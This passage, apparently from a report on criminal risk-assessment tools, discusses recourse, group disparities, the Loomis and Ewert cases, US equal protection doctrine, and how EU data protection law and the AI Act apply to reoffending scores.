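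Eight judges are too few to estimate how common this reaction is, though their agreement is striking. The study also does not establish whether defendants or their lawyers would find counterfactuals more useful, for instance in deciding which entry to check for errors.

### Whether a person should be able to change a forecast

Kothari and colleagues think that whether people should be able to change a model's prediction depends on what the model is for. In lending and hiring, they argue, predictions should respond to people's actions, because a refusal that someone cannot change shuts them out of credit or work. In moderating online content, predictions should be fixed, because otherwise people who post harmful material could evade detection by changing superficial details.

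Defendants have a great deal to lose from a bad score, and courts have reason to worry about answers that people can adjust to get a better one. Static facts from official records are hard to manipulate. They also predict reoffending, and a prediction can be accurate even if the defendant can't change it. On this view, a tool should estimate risk as accurately as possible, and the judge should decide what the defendant deserves.

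However, a score made only of static facts gives no credit for reform. Someone who has stopped using drugs and found work gets the same score as someone of the same age and record who has done neither. At sentencing, the court can learn about the difference in other ways. The objection is stronger in prison, where staff assess the same person repeatedly over several years, and a score that changes only with age gives prisoners no reason to think their efforts count.

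A feature that defendants can change is worth adding only if a change in it reflects a real change in risk. Establishing that takes evidence about what happens to people after they change. Anna could lower her score by moving south, but the move would not make her less likely to offend. A developer could give everyone recourse by subtracting points for attending a one-hour class, but the forecasts would probably get worse.

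Excluding everything that people can alter can also make a model's predictions worse. In another experiment, on detecting automated Twitter accounts, Cheon and colleagues found that a model restricted to unalterable features had an AUC of 0.570, compared with 0.763 for an unrestricted model. They then tested 901 candidate models for responsiveness and found one that was hard to manipulate and had an AUC of 0.727. An agency worried about manipulation could therefore test individual features before excluding all the changeable ones.

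### Unequal recourse between groups

Two people with the same score can have very different chances of lowering it. In the tool that rated Emil, a 30-year-old with four convictions, no job and no drug programme scores 4 and is high risk. If he finds a job, his score falls to 3 and he is no longer high risk. Emil has only two convictions, but nothing he does can take him out of the high-risk category until he turns 25. Comparing error rates between age groups would not reveal this difference, because error rates do not measure whether people can change their scores.

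Lawless and colleagues treat such differences as a form of discrimination that is hard to notice because it can arise from a combination of features. Kothari and colleagues connect loan and job refusals that applicants cannot change with rights to equal opportunity. If a loan or a job should be open to everyone on some achievable terms, a model whose terms only some groups can meet wrongs the others, even if its predictions are accurate.

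This reasoning applies less clearly to forecasts of crime. If people under 25 reoffend more often at every level of criminal history, an accurate score has to rate them as higher risk, and some of them will be unable to reach the lowest category. Giving them the same access to that category would require understating their risk or overstating someone else's. Age also differs from sex because everyone who lives long enough leaves the younger group, though a defendant may turn 25 too late to affect the sentence in question.

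In Pennsylvania, moreover, the groups differ in the best label that any record could have earned them, but not in recourse in the ordinary sense. On the day of sentencing, neither a woman nor a man of 23 can change their age, sex or convictions. The complaint is therefore better described as direct reliance on age and sex, and it has to be judged by the label's effects.

The label has a limited official role. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, a low or high score puts the note "Additional Information Recommended" on the sentencing form, while a typical score adds nothing. The note is meant to help courts find candidates for alternatives such as treatment programmes, and the commission explicitly rejects using the tool to increase punishment. Young men with clean records therefore do not get a note that could have led a judge to consider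 a milder sentence.

Other rules reduce the effect on some of these defendants. Under the Pennsylvania Code, a judge who doesn't order a pre-sentence report must give a reason if the defendant is under 21, is a first-time offender or could be imprisoned for a year or more. This rule doesn't cover a 23-year-old man with one old, minor conviction who faces less than a year in prison. The tool also can't rate him low risk, which could prompt the judge to look more closely at him.

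## Contesting a score: courts and the right to an explanation

A defendant who cannot improve a score may still argue that it is wrong, that the judge should not have used it, or that the agency must explain it. The best-known challenge is Eric Loomis's case against the use of COMPAS, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that put him at high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge nevertheless cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history,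 in ruling out probation. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis then asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because the formula was secret, used data about groups to assess him, and took gender into account. The state supreme court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use COMPAS.

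### The secret formula and the use of gender

Loomis based his objection to secrecy on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had read information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court found his case different because he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could check those answers and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

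This protects a defendant against errors in the inputs but not in how the tool weights them. In the invented county, a defendant could confirm that their age, address and arrests were recorded correctly without learning that an arrest counts double for residents of the North. They would have no reason to object to the address, because it would be correct.

On the second argument, the court agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. It accepted the score as one factor among several, but warned that a sentence based mainly on it could violate due process.

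The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that the formula treated being male as a risk factor. The State argued that everyone took the same assessment, but that the software then ranked each person against others of the same gender. Being male would raise the score under Loomis's account, but would usually lower it under the State's if men tend to have higher raw scores. For example, if a raw score is higher than 72% of men's scores and 86% of women's, ranking by gender gives a man with that score an 8 and a woman a 9.

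The court did not settle which account was right. It held that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. The accuracy argument fits Loomis's account better than the State's. Adding points for men can bring predictions closer to the actual reoffending rates of both sexes. If people are ranked within their own sex, a man and a woman can both get an 8 even though the man is more likely to reoffend, which makes them harder to compare.

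### What an audit could have added

An auditor with the right to query COMPAS could have settled the dispute about gender by changing the gender entry in Loomis's file and running the program again. ICE curves for his other answers would have shown which of them put him in the high-risk category, and whether a mistake in any one answer could have changed his category.

Loomis could not obtain such an audit because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and he had no right to run the software. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that few answers were available. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. If every agency has full access to the scoring process, as Northpointe later stated, the state's corrections department could have run the audit.

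Even an audit that found serious flaws in the score might not have won Loomis a new sentence. The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the supreme court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. The judge's statement is hard to test, but a defendant in this position has to prove both that the score was flawed and that it affected the sentence.

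The Wisconsin Supreme Court did require every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
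- its developers intended it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that studies have raised questions about minority defendants, but not whether the score at hand is too high, or by how much. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction an appeal court would struggle to check. Abrahamson made a more demanding proposal, that judges discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, for which they would need the kind of figures an audit produces.

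### Ewert: who has to show that a tool works

Two years later, the outcome of *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) in the Supreme Court of Canada depended on whether the prison service had checked that its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, was serving two life sentences and had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools used to assess psychopathy or the risk of reoffending, which their developers had tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. Staff had considered results from some of these tools when deciding on his security classification, his requests for escorted leave and whether to recommend parole.

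Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an independent opinion, but never did.

Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about an offender is as accurate as possible. At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the results were likely to be false. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were inaccurate, only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to find out. To keep using them, the service would at a minimum have to research the question.

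The lack of evidence therefore counted against the agency in *Ewert* but against the defendant in *Loomis*, because Ewert could rely on a statute about accurate information and Loomis had no such statute. Two of the nine Canadian judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping, not research into the tools.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because they required him to prove an effect. To establish unequal treatment, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, and Hart's testimony did not show this. The court's declaration also left every past decision about him in place, so he would have to challenge each one separately.

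A feature-effect audit would not have supplied the missing evidence. Suppose a tool adds 3 points for having no steady job, whatever the prisoner's ethnicity. The audit would show the same employment effect for everyone. But if many Indigenous prisoners come from places with few jobs, unemployment may predict their reoffending less well. An auditor would find this by comparing reoffending rates among people with the same score. If 40% of Indigenous prisoners with a high score reoffended, compared with 60% of others with that score, the tool would be overestimating the Indigenous group's risk, even though it doesn't use ethnicity directly.

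### Race, sex and proxies under American equal protection law

In the United States, a claim that a public body treated someone unequally usually rests on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The legal test depends on how the risk tool uses a characteristic such as race or sex.

| Use in the tool | What the government must justify | What evidence of reliance does |
|---|---|---|
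| Race is an input | A compelling interest that it cannot serve in a less racial way | Brings the tool under this test, without proof of hostility |
| Sex is an input | An important aim to which the use of sex is substantially related | Brings the tool under this test; the dispute is then about the justification |
| A proxy for race or sex is an input | Usually only a rational connection to a legitimate aim | Supports a claim of intentional discrimination but does not prove it |

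Explicit use of race is the easiest case for a claimant. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a psychologist told a Texas jury that being Black increased the statistical probability of future violence. The case concerned the defence lawyer's mistake in calling this witness, but the US Supreme Court added that a state could not constitutionally argue that a defendant was dangerous because of his race. If an ICE curve showed that a tool's score rose when only the race entry changed, the agency using the tool would have great difficulty defending the score.

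The law on sex is less settled. *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which Loomis cited, concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state relied on figures showing that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drink-driving. The US Supreme Court found the link between sex and drink-driving too weak to justify the law. Critics argue that sex-based risk scores make the same mistake by judging individuals on group statistics. Defenders of the scores reply that sex predicts reoffending much better than it predicted drink-driving in Oklahoma, and that ignoring it overstates women's risk.

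*Loomis* did not resolve this. In the brief for Loomis, Rosenberg (2015) put gender first among the due process arguments but made no equal protection claim. In a case with such a claim, an audit could provide direct evidence on the justification for using sex by comparing the tool's accuracy with and without it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had such a comparison when it decided to keep sex in its formula.

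A claimant who challenges a tool's use of proxies for race or sex generally has to prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants, and the US Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not violate the Constitution. The Court added in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that officials must have chosen the rule at least partly "because of" its unequal effect, not merely "in spite of" it, so proof that they knew about the effect is not enough on its own.

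An audit can prove that the invented county's formula relies indirectly on race through the address, but a court would probably uphold the formula if staff had included the address only because it predicted arrests.

Statistical evidence of racial disparity has failed in court before. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the defendant relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia, which found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The US Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but upheld his death sentence, because the study did not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

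Evidence of reliance can still help prove discriminatory purpose. Courts may infer purpose from circumstances such as the history of a decision, departures from normal procedure and the size of the effect. Suppose the county's analysts had reported that a formula without the address predicted arrests equally well, and officials had kept the address without giving a reason. The audit would weaken the innocent explanation that they kept it to improve predictions, though it would not prove their actual reason. Emails between officials about who lived in the North would be stronger evidence of purpose.

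The same law complicates the remedy. Yang and Dobbie propose including race when fitting the model and then giving everyone the same average value for it when calculating scores, much as OXREC's developers did with migration background. They argue that this is constitutional because nobody's own race affects their score. But the fitting still uses race, so a court that objected to any use of race could reject a tool designed to reduce indirect reliance on it.

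### European data protection and the limits of the credit-scoring ruling

European law gives people more general rights to information about automated decisions, but the strongest of these rights do not clearly cover criminal justice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply when police, prosecutors, prisons and other competent authorities handle personal data to prevent or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. Directive (EU) 2016/680 applies instead.

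The EU's Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. It also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. People can ask which data an authority holds about them and have errors corrected. However, unlike the GDPR, the directive does not expressly entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Its preamble mentions an explanation, but a preamble does not create a right by itself.

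The missing phrase was central to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. The scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her little about how it had calculated the rating, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit was very good.

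The Court held that the GDPR gives people a real right to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation is meant to let the person dispute the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what an ICE curve or a counterfactual explanation shows.

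An auditor, however, cannot use such an explanation in place of the formula. An auditor needs OXREC's coefficients to calculate the effect of each feature, although giving them to Joost, the man on probation in the earlier example, would not satisfy the Court's standard for an explanation. A good explanation for Joost might be that his estimated risk would fall from 42% to 30% if he did not abuse drugs. He could use it to dispute the drug entry, but not to find out whether the tool overestimates the risk of people with a migration background.

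The ruling also limits secrecy claims. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A similar procedure would have let the Wisconsin judges examine COMPAS without making the formula public.

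There are two obstacles to using this ruling against a reoffending score. It interprets the GDPR, not the directive, and it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas judges and probation officers make the final decision themselves. An earlier ruling reduces the second obstacle. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A defendant could argue that a judge who follows nearly every score also draws strongly on them. But frequent agreement, such as that between Dutch officers and OXREC, would not be enough to prove that the judge relied on the scores this heavily.

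### The AI Act's ban, duties and dates

The EU's AI Act applies more directly to risk tools. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act's preamble includes nationality, place of residence, debt and number of children among its examples of traits.

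What the ban covers depends largely on the word "solely". A police force that flagged people as future offenders from their address and debts alone would break the ban, but a probation officer could probably still combine a score with a convicted person's file and an interview. The ban also exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

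Reoffending tools outside the ban generally count as high-risk under the Act when law enforcement authorities use them. In the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these authorities include, besides the police, those responsible for carrying out criminal penalties, which can include prisons and probation services. But the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its output. Whether a short, fixed formula such as OXREC's qualifies is open to argument, so the most readable tools could fall outside the Act.

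Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Public authorities must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties would give an auditor much of what was missing in the COMPAS dispute, though outsiders would not automatically see the documents.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the authority for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, so it suits probation and prison decisions better than the GDPR does. Yet an authority might satisfy it by explaining how staff used the score, without saying how each feature affected it. National or EU law can also restrict the right.

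The July 2026 amendment postponed most of this. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The duties for tools that predict reoffending now begin on 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to systems in the same high-risk category, so defendants may be unable to use it before then.

As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities longer to bring existing high-risk systems into line, until 2 August 2030, unless a significant change in design made the duties apply sooner. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment kept that date. On those terms, a version of OXREC that returned before December 2027 and then stayed the same could run until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The ban on predictions based on profiling alone has no such grace period.

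### Testing for ethnic bias requires ethnic data

European discrimination law can prohibit an unjustified proxy without proof of intent, which gives claimants there an advantage over American ones. This allowed the Dutch inspectorate to object to OXREC's use of neighbourhood and income. But many European agencies do not record ethnicity, partly because data protection law treats it as sensitive, whereas American courts and jails usually record race. When an agency leaves ethnicity out of its files, even to avoid discrimination, it is hard for the agency to check whether it discriminates. Reliance on sex is easier to test because sex is not on the EU's list of sensitive data.

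The amended AI Act partly resolves this dilemma. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the legislators describe finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. The earlier rule let only developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose. The new rule, in force since 27 July 2026, also covers the authorities that use those systems, as well as AI systems outside the high-risk category. In the preamble, the legislators link the new rule to the directive on criminal justice data as well as to the GDPR.

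*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the use of sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the test. The agency must limit reuse, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These limits matter because a probation service could misuse a list of its clients' ethnic origins or lose it in a data breach. The EU's data protection bodies urged legislators in January 2026 to keep such safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

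Two of the conditions could make audits harder. The agency is not allowed to share the sensitive data with other parties, which seems to rule out giving the file to a university or journalists, as Broward County did with its COMPAS scores. Outside auditors could still write the test and have agency staff run it, but they would have to trust the agency's data and its report of the results. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to repeat an audit after someone questions it, or to check whether the bias has returned in a later version of the tool.

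An agency might avoid holding ethnic data by having a national statistics office match the scores to its own records and return only group averages. For OXREC, the office could report the average neighbourhood score and the reoffending rate at each risk level for people with and without a migration background. If such figures were good enough, the agency could not claim that it needed a file of named people. Group averages would not be enough to draw ICE curves for individuals or search for small groups with unusual effects, so the choice of test affects whether the agency may use the sensitive data.

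Article 4a, the new rule, allows agencies that use a tool someone else developed to look for bias but explicitly does not require them to. Developers of high-risk tools will have to examine their data for bias once that duty begins. Until then, a person who suspects that a score works against their ethnic group may depend on an agency choosing to run a test whose result could be used against the agency.
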